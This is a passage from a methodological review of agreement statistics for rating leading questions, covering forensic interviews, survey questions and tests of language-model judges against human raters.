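| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Positive agreement | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Both samples have 40 disagreements, but the raters agreed on only 30 flags in the first and 480 in the second. Kappa is higher in the second because random flagging would produce only 50 percent agreement there, so the raters' 96 percent is much further above chance.

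Researchers often enrich their samples with more of the rare category than occurs naturally, because a random sample might contain too few leading questions to learn anything from. In *SparkMe*, for example, raters scored how well interviews covered their topics, in a sample with 20 items at each of five rating levels. The alpha of 0.65 is evidence that the raters could tell the levels apart, but it doesn't predict alpha for ordinary interviews, where some levels are probably much more common than others.

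Enriching a sample with leading questions changes the scores even if the raters work exactly as before. Suppose each rater flags 80 percent of leading questions and 2 percent of the others, and their errors are independent. When the share of leading questions rises from 5 to 50 percent, kappa rises from about 0.52 to 0.63 and positive agreement from 0.55 to 0.78. Percentage agreement falls from about 95 to 82 percent, and AC1 falls from 0.94 to 0.65. Depending on the measure, a reader could conclude that the raters had become better or worse. The same problem arises between natural samples with different base rates. *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation*, a biology paper, describes kappa as hard to compare across studies for this reason.

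An enriched sample is still useful if the team knows how it chose the questions. Suppose the first rater labels 1,000 questions and flags 50. The second rater then gets those 50 and a random 50 of the other 950, and flags 30 of the first group and one of the second. Positive agreement in this sample is 0.74. But each question in the second group stands for 19 questions in the full set, so the one flag there counts as 19. With this correction, positive agreement is about 0.61. That figure is uncertain, because a second flag in the second group would have lowered it to 0.51.

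### A score of zero at 96 percent agreement

Hagsand and colleagues' first study contains an extreme case of the base-rate problem. The code "emotion provocation" covers attempts to manipulate a suspect's feelings, such as by appealing to their conscience. Two coders agreed on it 96.3 percent of the time, yet alpha was 0.00.

Two coders each coded the same nine interrogations, split into a beginning, a middle and an end, for a total of 27 blocks. The published figures fit a single disagreement, in which one coder marked one block and the other marked none. They would then agree on 26 of 27 blocks, or 96.3 percent, and the observed disagreement would be 1/27. With one mark among 54 labels, the disagreement expected by chance would also be 1/27, so alpha would be zero.

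The same study's code for presenting evidence also had 96.3 percent agreement, but its alpha was 0.78. These figures are consistent with the coders disagreeing on one block and both marking two others. If so, those two shared marks explain the whole difference between the alphas of 0.00 and 0.78.

Hagsand and colleagues considered alpha misleading in such cases because the large number of zeros lowered it. They also reported percentage agreement and described the reliability as acceptable. They are right that an alpha of zero doesn't prove the coders were bad at recognizing emotion provocation. But the sample was too small to test this code. The 96.3 percent agreement doesn't show that the coders were good at recognizing emotion provocation, since they apparently never both saw it in the same block, and positive agreement would therefore also be zero.

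The second study had more material, with 81 double-coded blocks. Percentage agreement on emotion provocation was slightly lower, at 93.8 percent, but alpha was higher, at 0.66. The larger sample may not be the only reason for the higher alpha, because the researchers had also revised the coding scheme and used different coders.

In the second study, Hagsand and colleagues calculated agreement for all "inappropriate" questions together, not for leading questions separately. The group also includes forced choices, multiple questions and some closed questions. Agreement was 95.9 percent and alpha was 0.66. Leading questions made up only about a tenth of the group, so the coders could have disagreed about every one of them without changing these figures much.

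### The dispute over AC1 and kappa

Some researchers think AC1 should replace kappa for rare codes. Roberts and colleagues chose AC1 to compare ratings of survey questions because kappa and similar measures are "unstable when base rates are low". They cite *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-authored.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) go further in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. Three evaluators in their study classified 57 medical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84 percent and AC1 was 0.88, but kappa was only 0.04. Zec and colleagues consider the kappa value paradoxical and the AC1 value plausible, because AC1 is in line with the observed agreement.

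The counts in their paper suggest a less favorable reading. All three evaluators agreed on 48 trials, which is the 84 percent, and disagreed on the other nine. One evaluator never used the label "community", and the other two used it ten times between them, so only one of the nine trials got this label from two evaluators, and the other eight got it from one. The evaluators agreed that most trials had randomized individuals, but they hardly agreed at all on which ones had randomized communities. Kappa reflects this disagreement, which AC1 obscures. Kappa is imprecise here, though, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1 to 1.

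A more general objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when raters agree only by chance. Suppose two raters each flag 5 percent of questions at random. They agree on 90.5 percent of the questions, and kappa is zero because chance alone would produce that much agreement, but AC1 is about 0.90. Many researchers label kappa values above 0.80 "almost perfect", following Landis and Koch, who admitted that their labels were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends AC1 because it is less sensitive to rare categories, but warns that its values can't be compared with kappa's and that the labels don't apply to it.

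Defenders of AC1 could reply that real raters don't flag at random. They read "What would you like the city to do with the lot?" and correctly decide that it isn't leading. If they do this 930 times, it seems wrong to treat most of their agreement as luck, as the kappa formula does. This is a reasonable point. The two measures define chance agreement differently, so mathematics alone can't settle which is correct.

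For leading questions, however, the raters' main task is to find the few that are leading, and they can fail at this and still have a high AC1. In Roberts and colleagues' data, for example, an expert used two codes about a question's instructions and found 68 problems in 118 survey questions. GPT-4 found 11, including 10 of the expert's (counts calculated from the published rates). Percentage agreement was 75 percent, GPT-4's highest with this expert on any part of the manual, but a model that flagged nothing would have reached 71 percent. If we pool the two codes, AC1 is about 0.65, which could suggest that GPT-4 can stand in for the expert, but kappa is only 0.19 and positive agreement 0.25.

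It is therefore fine to report AC1, but not on its own. Kappa is indeed unstable when codes are rare, and the best response is to collect more flagged questions.

### Single questions and whole interviews

A team may care more about how leading an interview was overall than about individual questions. Hagsand and colleagues scored each interrogation with an existing measure, the Appropriate Question Differential. It subtracts the number of inappropriate questions from the number of appropriate ones and divides the result by the sum of the two, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

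Two raters can agree on such a score without flagging any of the same questions. Suppose an interview has 20 questions and each rater flags two, with no overlap. Both raters' scores are (18 − 2) / 20, or 0.8, but their positive agreement on individual questions is zero.

Agreement on whole interviews can still be valuable. If raters' mistakes are random, some will cancel out over a long interview, and the totals may be accurate enough to show that one system prompt produces more leading questions than another. But raters may also agree on the totals just because the interviews differ in length. Both will flag more questions in interviews that contain more of them, even if each flags at random. Dividing each total by the number of questions in the interview removes this effect.

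Two raters' totals can also rise and fall together without matching. If one rater always flags twice as many questions as the other, their totals correlate perfectly even though they disagree on how leading every interview was. Teams should therefore use a measure that counts any difference between totals as disagreement, such as the version of alpha for numerical scores. It squares the difference, so a gap of four flags counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

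The right level for measuring agreement depends on how the team will use the ratings. If a city wants to set aside individual answers, raters need to agree on individual questions. Agreement on interview totals is what matters when a researcher compares the number of leading questions residents heard with how much they changed their minds.

### What a study should report

The most useful thing a study can publish is a table for each code that counts the questions both raters flagged, those only one flagged, and those neither flagged. Readers can then calculate whichever agreement measure they prefer. With three or more raters, the study can publish a table for each pair. The counts should come from the raters' independent labels, before any discussion. Leading questions should have their own table, even if the study later groups them with other faults.

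Next to the table, a study should report:

- percentage agreement, kappa or alpha, and positive agreement, with AC1 as an optional addition
- the share of questions that each rater flagged, because a large gap suggests that one of them has a stricter standard
- a confidence interval for each score, calculated by resampling whole interviews, since questions from the same interview tend to resemble one another
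- the number of interviews and questions that two raters labeled, and whether the team drew them at random or enriched the sample
- the unit, the amount of earlier conversation that raters saw, and whether they knew the respondent's reply or the study condition
- agreement on interview totals, if the study draws conclusions about whole interviews

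## How well human raters agree

Much of the evidence on human agreement comes from studies of forensic interviews. Coders in these studies sort everything the interviewer asks into types, such as open, yes/no and suggestive, and the studies usually report a single kappa for all the types together. These kappas are mostly high, but they give little evidence of whether two people would flag the same leading questions.

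### Agreement on question types

In *Online Simulation Training of Child Sexual Abuse Interviews With Feedback*, Haginoya, Yamamoto and colleagues (2020) had 32 Japanese students interview computer-generated children. An operator listened to each question and immediately assigned it one of 13 types, which the software used to choose the child's reply. The operators had practiced in pairs, taking turns as interviewer. Later, a trained student recoded a quarter of the interviews without knowing which interviewers had received feedback on their questions.

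For *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children*, Kask, Pompedda and colleagues (2022) collected about 35 interviews that Estonian police officers conducted with real children. Two of the authors both coded one of these interviews.

In *Preserving the Past*, Brown, Lewis and Lamb (2015) interviewed English schoolchildren about a safety lesson the researchers had staged. One colleague recoded a tenth of the interviews, and the lead coder also recoded a tenth.

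The table adds two studies whose coding schemes have already come up.

| Study | What the coders labeled | Material labeled twice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haginoya and colleagues | 13 question types | 1,475 questions | 0.63 (74% agreement) |
| Kask and colleagues | Recommended or not | 108 questions | 0.70 (85% agreement) |
| Kask and colleagues | Question type | The same interview | 0.79 (89% agreement) |
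| Baugerud and colleagues | Four question types | 6,653 questions | 0.85 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Types of interviewer prompt | 76 transcripts | 0.89 |
| Brown and colleagues (2015) | Prompts and children's answers | A tenth of the interviews | 0.58 to 0.96, mean 0.91 |

The teams' tasks were not equally hard, so ranking them by these numbers would be unfair. The Japanese coders had to choose a single type even when two applied. Their example of a "time" question, a type young children find hard to answer, is "When did your mom leave the park?", which also resembles their "directive" questions, which ask for details. So some of their disagreements were probably about which label fit best. Baugerud and colleagues' coders had only four types to choose from and could recognize leading questions largely by grammar.

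The Estonian figures are the least certain because they come from one officer's conversation with one child. The kappa of 0.70 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.83, which doesn't account for officers with other habits. The coders also agreed more often on a question's type than on whether it was recommended. This is puzzling because the type determines whether a question is recommended, so coders who agree on the first should also agree on the second. They may have judged the two separately, or the percentages may refer to different sets of questions.

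The American kappa comes from a large sample of transcripts in which interviewers and attorneys questioned alleged victims of sexual abuse. Baugerud and colleagues checked their scheme on these transcripts, but their study used interviews with the virtual child. Two coders each labeled a different half of those interviews, so agreement on them can't be calculated.

Røed, Baugerud and colleagues (2025), in *“And Then He Hit Me.” Disclosure Patterns in Forensic Interviews*, double-coded 40 transcripts and found the same kappas as Johnson and colleagues, 0.89 for prompts and 0.91 for children's answers. The two papers probably report the work of the same coders, because both come from a Norwegian national project on interviews with preschool children and describe the same training. The second result is therefore probably not an independent replication.

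Brown and colleagues' average kappa of 0.91 is the highest in the table, but at least one of their kappas was only 0.58. They don't report whether the 0.58 is for a type of question, a transcript or something else. They left suggestive prompts out of their analysis of the children's answers because the interviews contained so few.

*Enhancing questioning skills through child avatar chatbot training with feedback* mentions a kappa of 0.70 for 14 question types, but the wording doesn't make clear whether this was the agreement the coders reached or the standard they had to meet.

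### What a single kappa can hide

Suppose two raters sort the same 1,000 of the model's turns from the Mill Street interviews. Each finds 400 questions with words like "what" or "where", 300 yes/no questions, 250 acknowledgments such as "I see", and 50 leading questions. They agree on every "what" or "where" question and every acknowledgment. They both label the same 20 turns as leading, but each labels another 30 as leading that the other considers ordinary yes/no questions.

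The raters give the same label to 940 turns, or 94 percent. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares:

*P*e = 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.315

Kappa for all four types is (0.94 − 0.315) / (1 − 0.315), or about 0.91. But if we only ask whether each turn is leading, kappa is about 0.37 and positive agreement is 0.40. The raters could disagree about every leading question and still have a kappa of about 0.85 for all four types.

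The forensic coders may not have done this badly, but their published kappas can't rule it out. The confusion in the example is also realistic. In Johnson and colleagues' scheme, "Did he hit you?" is an ordinary yes/no question even if the child hasn't mentioned hitting. "Did he say anything when he touched you?" is suggestive if the child hasn't mentioned touching, because it takes the touching for granted. Both questions introduce something new and call for a yes or no, so a coder has to notice the assumption to tell them apart.

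Easy cases other than open questions can also raise kappa. In the Norwegian interviews, only 2.7 percent of nearly 40,000 prompts were invitations to tell the story freely, so much of the coders' agreement probably came from "uh-huh" and simple questions about who, what and where.

Røed and colleagues found that a suggestive prompt came immediately before 28 percent of the children's first reports of abuse, which is a serious criticism of the interviewers. The missing kappa for suggestive prompts matters because how far we can trust this percentage depends on how well coders recognize those prompts, not prompts in general. Even that kappa wouldn't measure agreement on leading questions alone, because the team combined leading prompts with "repeating" and "referring" ones in the suggestive category.

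A kappa calculated across all question types can also understate agreement on leading questions. The Japanese coders, whose kappa was 0.63, may have agreed well on suggestive questions but disagreed about which questions were too long or unclear.

Agreement can vary between codes, even when the same people apply them to the same transcripts. In Hagsand and colleagues' first study of police interrogations, alpha was 1.00 for collaborative techniques and −0.02 for confrontational ones, although the sample was tiny. Ivey and colleagues report a separate alpha of 0.68 among their three raters for leading questions by AI interviewers. This is lower than most of the kappas in the table, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to leading questions alone.

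### Agreement among survey reviewers

Survey researchers more often report agreement separately for each feature of a question. In *Improving the Question Appraisal System (QAS)*, Schaad, Jans and Scott tested a revised version of Willis and Lessler's manual. Two researchers, one with about two years of survey experience and the other with about seven, reviewed ten questions from a survey about opioids and marked which of 11 kinds of problem each question had. They had little training and no practice round.

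The two reviewers agreed on nine of the ten questions when judging inappropriate assumptions, and on eight when judging sensitivity and bias. This looks encouraging because these are the two categories closest to leading questions, but the paper doesn't report how many questions both reviewers flagged in either category. The second category covers sensitive topics as well as biased wording, and two people can easily agree that a question about taking opioids without a prescription is sensitive.

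Schaad and colleagues' results for another category show how misleading such a figure can be. They had added a check for "encoding", meaning whether respondents ever noticed and remembered what the question asks about. The two reviewers again agreed on eight of ten questions, all of which neither had flagged. The senior reviewer flagged the other two and the junior reviewer flagged none, so they never agreed that a question had an encoding problem.

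The reviewers agreed least about instructions and cultural references, with agreement on only four of the ten questions for each. They agreed that nine of the ten questions had some problem, which isn't surprising, because the senior reviewer had helped choose the ten as the ones most in need of review. But they named at least one problem in common for only five.

*Can survey item characteristics relevant to mode-specific measurement error be coded reliably?* (Bais, Schouten and colleagues, 2015) reports a much larger test, covering 16 features of the questions in 11 Dutch surveys. A conference paper on the study (Bais, Schouten and Toepoel, 2015) lists five features that coders could not label reliably: difficult language, sensitive information, emotional charge, "centrality" (whether a question goes beyond the respondent's interest, knowledge or experience), and whether a respondent might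 presume an item is a filter question.

The answer to a filter question determines which questions come next. The team treated filter questions as a single feature in a pilot, then split it into whether an item is a filter question and whether a respondent might think it is. The team considered the first clear enough to leave to one coder, who could presumably check it against the questionnaire. The second required coders to imagine what a respondent would think, which they couldn't do reliably. Raters have the same difficulty when a codebook defines leading questions by their likely effect.

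### Why raters disagree

Bais and colleagues attribute low agreement to features that are hard to define and judgments that are inherently subjective. Both problems apply to leading questions. A written rule can settle whether an open question with a hidden assumption counts as leading, but it helps less when raters must judge how strongly a question hints at an answer.

Missing context can also cause raters to disagree, or to agree on the wrong label. About 70 percent of Røed and colleagues' transcripts began at the part of the interview about the alleged abuse, so the coders could not read the introductory conversation. They still had to label a prompt as suggestive if it introduced something the child hadn't mentioned. If a child had mentioned an uncle's visit during the introduction, both coders might have wrongly labeled a later question about the visit as suggestive.

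Raters also need a way to record that they can't tell whether a question is leading. Rose and Klonis (2020) describe raters of student writing who still agreed poorly after revising their scoring guide several times. Their discussions showed that they understood the concepts differently. They then tried a new approach, inspired by the question of what a zero means. A low score can mean that a paper lacks some quality, or that it contains too little evidence to judge. Similarly, a rater may leave a question unflagged because she considers it neutral, or because she couldn't assess it without the earlier conversation.

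Raters sometimes need local knowledge to recognise a leading question. Suppose the model asks a resident, "Would you want the lot to end up like the old bus depot?" A rater from another city would see an ordinary comparison, but one who lives nearby knows that the depot stood derelict for ten years and that nobody would answer yes. Language can also affect agreement. Kask and colleagues found lower agreement when coders counted the details in children's answers, and suggest that Estonian grammar made it hard to separate the details from the case endings. A team that rates interviews in several languages should therefore not assume that agreement in one carries over to the others.

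Raters also get tired. The longest interview in Røed and colleagues' sample had 543 turns, and a coder near the end had to remember whether the child had mentioned something hundreds of turns earlier. A rater who has forgotten may flag a harmless question, and one who has stopped paying attention may miss a leading one. A team can detect fatigue by shuffling the interviews separately for each rater and checking whether agreement falls among those a rater read last. Having a rater recode some interviews also helps, but Brown and colleagues report a single range of kappas for both their lead coder's recoding and the comparison with a colleague, so readers can't tell how consistent the lead coder was.

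### Different thresholds or different concepts

Two raters may disagree about whether a question is leading because they define the term differently, or because they share a definition but differ in how strongly a question must suggest an answer before they flag it. A clearer definition addresses the first problem, while the second calls for examples of questions that just qualify and questions that just fall short.

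The usual agreement scores can't distinguish these cases. In the table, two pairs of raters each label 1,000 questions.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 45 |
| Only the first rater flags | 5 | 25 |
| Only the second rater flags | 45 | 25 |
| Neither flags | 905 | 905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Positive agreement | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In pair A, the second rater flags nearly every question that the first does, plus 45 more, which suggests that the second rater is stricter. In pair B, each rater flags 25 questions that the other considers acceptable, so a difference in strictness can't be the main reason they disagree.

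The counts alone don't show whether the raters in pair A differ only in their thresholds. The second rater might be counting a whole kind of question that the first ignores, such as open questions with a hidden assumption. The team can check this by reading the 45 extra questions. If they are milder versions of what both raters flag, the raters probably differ in their thresholds. If most contain a hidden assumption, the raters interpret the definition differently. In pair B, the raters may have different concepts of a leading question or may be careless. If they label the same questions again a few weeks later and mostly repeat their own flags, carelessness is unlikely.

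Another test is to show raters two questions at a time and ask which one pushes the respondent harder. Raters then don't have to decide how hard a question must push to count as leading. If they usually choose the same question in each pair but flag different numbers of questions as leading when judging them individually, they have a similar concept of a leading question and only need to agree on the threshold.

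Replacing a graded scale with a yes/no code is not enough to make ratings reliable. In Bais and colleagues' pilot, coders had trouble choosing between two degrees of "applicable" for sensitive information and centrality, so the team removed the middle option. Both features were still among the five that coders could not label reliably. With a yes/no code, coders must still decide how sensitive a question has to be to count as a yes. The team later listed scales with several levels as one possible remedy.

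Written reasons are often the quickest way to understand a disagreement. One of Schaad and colleagues' questions asked whether people were college students. The senior reviewer marked problems with clarity and assumptions, while the junior reviewer marked response categories, cultural references and consistency with other questions. Their codes didn't overlap, but their notes described much the same problem. The senior reviewer asked for a definition of "college student", and the junior reviewer pointed out that some people might not count a trade school as college.

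On other questions, the two reviewers seem to have differed in strictness. The senior reviewer usually found more problems. For example, the senior reviewer found three in a question about watching television, and the junior reviewer found none. But strictness explains only part of their disagreement, because the junior reviewer found four problems in a question about adult mentors and the senior reviewer found one.

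### Noise to average out or information to keep

Researchers differ on how to handle the disagreements that remain between coders. Bais and colleagues treat them mainly as an obstacle to studying whether certain features of questions lead to worse answers. They argue that such research can't be reliable if coders don't agree on which questions have those features. Their suggested remedies include leaving out some items, improving the definitions and having a computer apply them.

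Schaad and colleagues are less worried about disagreement, because they would rather have one reviewer find a problem than neither. They used both reviewers' notes on the college question to rewrite it, even though the codes didn't match. This approach suits a draft questionnaire, but a city reporting how often its interviewer asked leading questions can't simply count every flag from every rater, because adding raters would make the interviewer look worse.

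Another argument for keeping raters' disagreements applies to interviews about preferences. If two of five raters feel that a question pushes them toward the park, some residents may feel it too. A majority vote would classify the question as harmless, while reporting the two-fifths share would preserve a possible warning. But raters read transcripts looking for signs of pressure and residents don't, so the share of raters who flag a question doesn't estimate the share of residents it would influence.

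When two of five raters flag a question, the likelihood that it is leading also depends on how often raters flag neutral questions by mistake. Suppose 950 of 1,000 questions are neutral, and the raters' mistakes are independent. If each rater wrongly flags 2 percent of the neutral questions, about four of them will get two or more flags. If each wrongly flags 10 percent, about 77 will, which is more than the 50 questions that are actually leading. A question flagged by a minority of raters is therefore worth investigating only if the raters rarely make this mistake.

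Averaging ratings doesn't remove mistakes that raters share, such as those caused by a missing part of the transcript. A majority vote can also overrule the one rater who knows about the bus depot. A team can still use the majority label for its counts, but it should keep each rater's label and reason. When only one rater flags a question, the team should let that rater explain why before the others outvote them.

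## How well language-model judges match human raters

Few researchers have measured how well a language-model judge recognizes leading questions. Ivey and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing a model's judgments with people's on excerpts from AI-led interviews. Most other studies had models label related features, such as flaws in draft survey questions or whether a question is open or closed.

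### A judge for AI-led interviews

In Ivey and colleagues' test, five AI interviewers asked questions about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. Three people from sociology, public health and human-computer interaction rated the 100 human and simulated excerpts. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model.

For leading questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 among the three raters and 0.70 between the judge and the raters' median. The median of three raters is easier to agree with than a single rater, so the difference doesn't show that the judge is slightly better than a person.

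We can estimate how much easier. Assume that each rater's score is the excerpt's true score plus an independent, bell-shaped error, and set the variance of one rater's scores to 1. An alpha of 0.68 between two raters then means that 0.68 of this variance comes from true differences between excerpts and 0.32 from error. The median of three such raters has an error variance of about 0.45 × 0.32, or 0.14. For a fourth rater who is exactly as accurate as the others, the observed and expected disagreement with the median are

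*D*o = 0.32 + 0.14 = 0.46

*D*e = 1 + (0.68 + 0.14) = 1.82

alpha = 1 − 0.46 / 1.82, or about 0.75

An equally accurate person should therefore reach about 0.75, but the judge reached 0.70. The table applies the same calculation to the other measures that Ivey and colleagues checked with alpha. Adaptiveness is how well the interviewer's questions respond to the answers, and coherence is how logically the questions follow one another.

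| Measure | Among the three raters | Judge and median | Equally accurate fourth rater and median (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptiveness | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Leading questions | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Support and rapport | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Unclear questions | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The judge did at least as well as the estimate on the two overall impressions of the interviewer, but fell short on the three measures that require picking out particular utterances, including leading questions. The shortfalls are small, and with 100 excerpts an alpha of 0.70 could easily be off by 0.1. The estimates are also rough, because real ratings are counts or short scales and their errors aren't bell-shaped. The judge was probably about as good as one of the raters at recognizing leading questions, or slightly worse.

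Ivey and colleagues don't say whether they calculated alpha on single turns or on whole excerpts. If they used one count per excerpt, as the number of human judgments suggests, the result supports using the judge to compare two versions of the city's interviewer, but not using its flags to set aside individual residents' answers.

Two features of the test also limit how far the result applies to other interviews. All five interviewers ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, and another model might lead respondents in ways the judge recognizes less well. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also generated the simulated respondents' answers. It didn't write the questions it judged, but a model may find a conversation easier to interpret when it wrote half of it. Separate alphas for the human and simulated excerpts would show whether this matters, but Ivey and colleagues report only a combined one.

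### A correlation of 0.98 that doesn't test the judge

Ivey and colleagues report a more impressive number for leading questions, a correlation of 0.98. They had each of the five interviewers conduct studies on all three topics, once with people and once with simulated participants. The judge counted the leading questions in every interview, and they compared the average counts for the 15 pairs of studies. The correlation shows that the judge's counts in simulated interviews are a good predictor of its counts in interviews with people.

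The correlation doesn't show that the judge flags the right questions, because the same judge counted leading questions in the interviews with people and in those with simulated participants. If it flagged every question that began with "So" and no others, an interviewer who often began questions that way would get high counts in both sets of interviews, and the correlation could still be close to 1.

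For two other measures, comfort and overall experience, the people interviewed gave the ratings, and the judge rated only the simulated interviews. The correlations between the two sets of ratings were 0.60 and 0.67, the lowest of the 12 that Ivey and colleagues report. One likely reason is that the judge's impression of an interview differs from the respondent's. Another is that the simulated participants objected openly to uncomfortable questions, while people tended to keep quiet and mention them in the survey afterward.

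The number of leading questions seems to depend mostly on the interviewer and very little on who answers. When Ivey and colleagues replaced the simulated participants' model with a tiny one, the average correlation across all measures fell from 0.86 to 0.62, but the correlation for leading questions fell only to 0.93. A city could therefore use simulations that use a tiny model to compare system prompts before it interviews any residents, as long as someone has separately checked the judge's counts against human counts.

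### Survey questions and a judge that rarely flags

Roberts and colleagues tested models with a much more detailed codebook, the 27-code manual for draft survey questions. Students on a master's course had written 118 questions and used the manual to code their own, and an expert then reviewed all 118. In September 2025, the team gave the same task to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The prompt contained the manual's instructions but no examples of flawed questions.

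The average AC1 across the codes was 0.36 between GPT-4 and the expert, 0.38 between the students and the expert, and 0.62 between GPT-4 and the students. Roberts and colleagues conclude that language models detect problems more like novices than like experts. But agreement differed greatly between the two codes closest to "leading". The table shows how many of the 118 questions each reviewer flagged, with the overlaps calculated from the published counts.

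| | Inappropriate assumptions (4a) | Socially acceptable response implied (6c) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the expert | 86 | 70 |
| Flagged by GPT-4 | 39 | 1 |
| Flagged by both GPT-4 and the expert | 31 | 0 |
| Flagged by the students | 29 | 42 |
| Flagged by both the students and the expert | 24 | 33 |

GPT-4 found more of the inappropriate assumptions that the expert had identified than the students did. But it missed all 70 questions that the expert said implied a socially acceptable answer. It flagged only one question for this problem, and the expert had not flagged that question.

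A reviewer can often find an assumption by reading the question closely, but has to know what people approve of to notice that one answer sounds more respectable than another. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4 missed problems most often when spotting them required social or cultural judgment. This suggests it may do poorly on interviews about preferences, where a question like "Would you want to give local children somewhere safe to play?" makes a "no" embarrassing without containing a false assumption.

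Roberts and colleagues caution that the expert's flags may include many false alarms. But a difference in strictness can't easily explain why there was no overlap. A reviewer who was merely more reluctant to flag than the expert would still flag the clearest cases, and the expert should have flagged those too.

Other tests have found that models flag more than people do. Roberts and colleagues describe a study by Metheney and Yehle, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 apply a shortened version of the same manual to 262 questions. In about 15 percent of cases, the models flagged problems that a human expert hadn't, particularly unfair presumptions. In about 5 percent, the expert flagged problems that the models hadn't. Whether a model flags too much or too little therefore depends on the prompt, the questions and the person it is compared with, as well as on the model.

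### Three experts and a newer model

For 30 of the questions, Roberts and colleagues added two more experts, a second novice and a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the AC1 values for pairs of reviewers, again averaged over the codes:

| Pair | AC1 |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| GPT-4 and an expert | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Claude and an expert | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| A novice and an expert | 0.26 to 0.48 |
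| Two novices | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 and Claude | 0.73 |

Measured by AC1, each model agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. However, this comparison makes the models look better than they are, because AC1 tends to be higher when reviewers seldom flag anything. GPT-4 flagged about 15 percent of the possible problems and Claude about 23 percent. Two reviewers who flagged at random at these rates would have an AC1 of about 0.55, compared with only about 0.05 at the rates of the two strictest experts, who flagged about 45 and 39 percent.

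Low flagging rates probably also explain why both models agreed best with the second expert, who flagged the fewest problems of the three. They also account for much of the agreement between the two models. The rest of that agreement doesn't show that the models are right, because models trained on similar text may miss the same problems. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person.

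Hit rates are more informative here. A hit rate is the share of the first expert's flags that another reviewer also gave. For a group of five codes that Roberts and colleagues associate with biased answers, the rates on the 30 questions were:

- 67 percent for the other experts
- 62 percent for Claude
- 42 percent for the novices
- 21 percent for GPT-4

Claude's higher hit rate is encouraging because it shows that not every language model misses as many leading questions as GPT-4. But Claude also flagged more questions that the expert did not, so part of its higher hit rate may come from flagging more often.

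The 62 percent hit rate covers five codes, and only the one for implied answers comes close to measuring leading questions. The others cover difficult recall, difficult calculations, sensitive topics and sensitive wording. A combined figure like this can be misleading. On the full set of 118 questions, GPT-4's hit rate averaged 24 percent across the five codes, but it was 43 percent for calculations, 40 percent for sensitive topics, 31 percent for recall, 5 percent for sensitive wording and zero for implied answers.

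### Classifiers trained on forensic questions

Researchers can also train a model on questions that people have already labeled, instead of describing the categories to a general-purpose model. Szojka, Yashraj and Lyon (2025), in *Automated Question Type Coding of Forensic Interviews and Trial Testimony*, did this with 351,920 utterances by interviewers and attorneys in child sexual abuse cases in Los Angeles County. More than 50 research assistants had labeled the utterances by type over 15 years. The team trained RoBERTa, a small language model with about 125 million adjustable parameters, on 85 percent of them and tested it on the rest.

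The model sorted utterances into invitations to talk freely, wh- questions, option-posing questions, and non-questions such as instructions, supportive remarks and "uh-huh". The table gives the model's sensitivity and specificity for each category, with the human labels taken as correct.

| Category | Share of all utterances | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 6% | 96% | 99% |
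| Wh- questions | 38% | 96% | 98% |
| Option-posing questions | 38% | 95% | 98% |
| Non-questions | 18% | 95% | 98% |

The model's labels matched the human labels 95 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.93. That kappa is higher than any human kappa for question types described earlier except one team's best. The model did well even on invitations, which make up only 6 percent of the utterances. So a model can easily recognize a rare category, given enough examples.

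Szojka and colleagues then checked which label was right when the model and the original coders disagreed. Two experienced assistants relabeled the 2,360 disputed utterances without seeing either label, and a third settled their differences. The new labels matched the model's 59 percent of the time and the original coders' 38 percent of the time. The coders had missed many invitations that contained a specific detail, such as a request to tell everything about the day the child got a dog. After the team corrected the disputed labels, agreement rose to 98 percent and kappa to 0.97.

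This correction is useful but one-sided. It can show that the model was right where it seemed wrong, but it can't uncover cases where the model and the coders made the same mistake, because nobody relabeled those. Szojka and colleagues acknowledge this. Such shared mistakes are likely, since the model learned from the coders' labels, including any consistent errors.

The team also split the utterances at random between training and testing, so questions from the same interview could end up in both sets. Because interviewers reuse phrases and often follow a script, the training data may have contained wording very similar to the test questions. A harder test would keep whole interviews, or all interviews by the same interviewer, out of the training data.

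*AI avatar tells you what happened* (Haginoya, Ibe and colleagues, 2023) describes an older classifier trained to sort questions to a virtual child into 11 types. It was 71 percent accurate on a random portion of the existing data. When 42 professionals held new interviews, it agreed with human coders on only 52 percent of the questions (kappa = 0.42). Unlike before, speech-recognition software transcribed the questions, which may have contributed to the lower agreement. The drop is still a good reason to test a classifier on new interviews.

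### Question types are a poor substitute for leading questions

Szojka and colleagues did not try to identify suggestive questions. They point out that most suggestive questions are option-posing. However, treating every option-posing utterance as leading would produce far too many false positives. If 5 percent of utterances are leading and all of them are among the 38 percent that pose options, only about one in eight flagged utterances would be leading.

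It would also miss leading questions with an open form. Szojka and colleagues' example is "how did he touch you?", asked before the child has mentioned any touching. The model would presumably label this, correctly, as a wh- question.

Haginoya and colleagues' classifier included two types of suggestive question. One type assumed details the child hadn't mentioned, and the other applied pressure without such details, as in "I know that you have something to talk about, tell me!" The program represented meaning crudely, by counting short sequences of characters. The team added a list of abuse-related keywords to catch suggestive questions that looked like good ones. For example, "Tell me about someone hurting you" has the form of an invitation, but the word "hurting" flags it as possibly suggestive.

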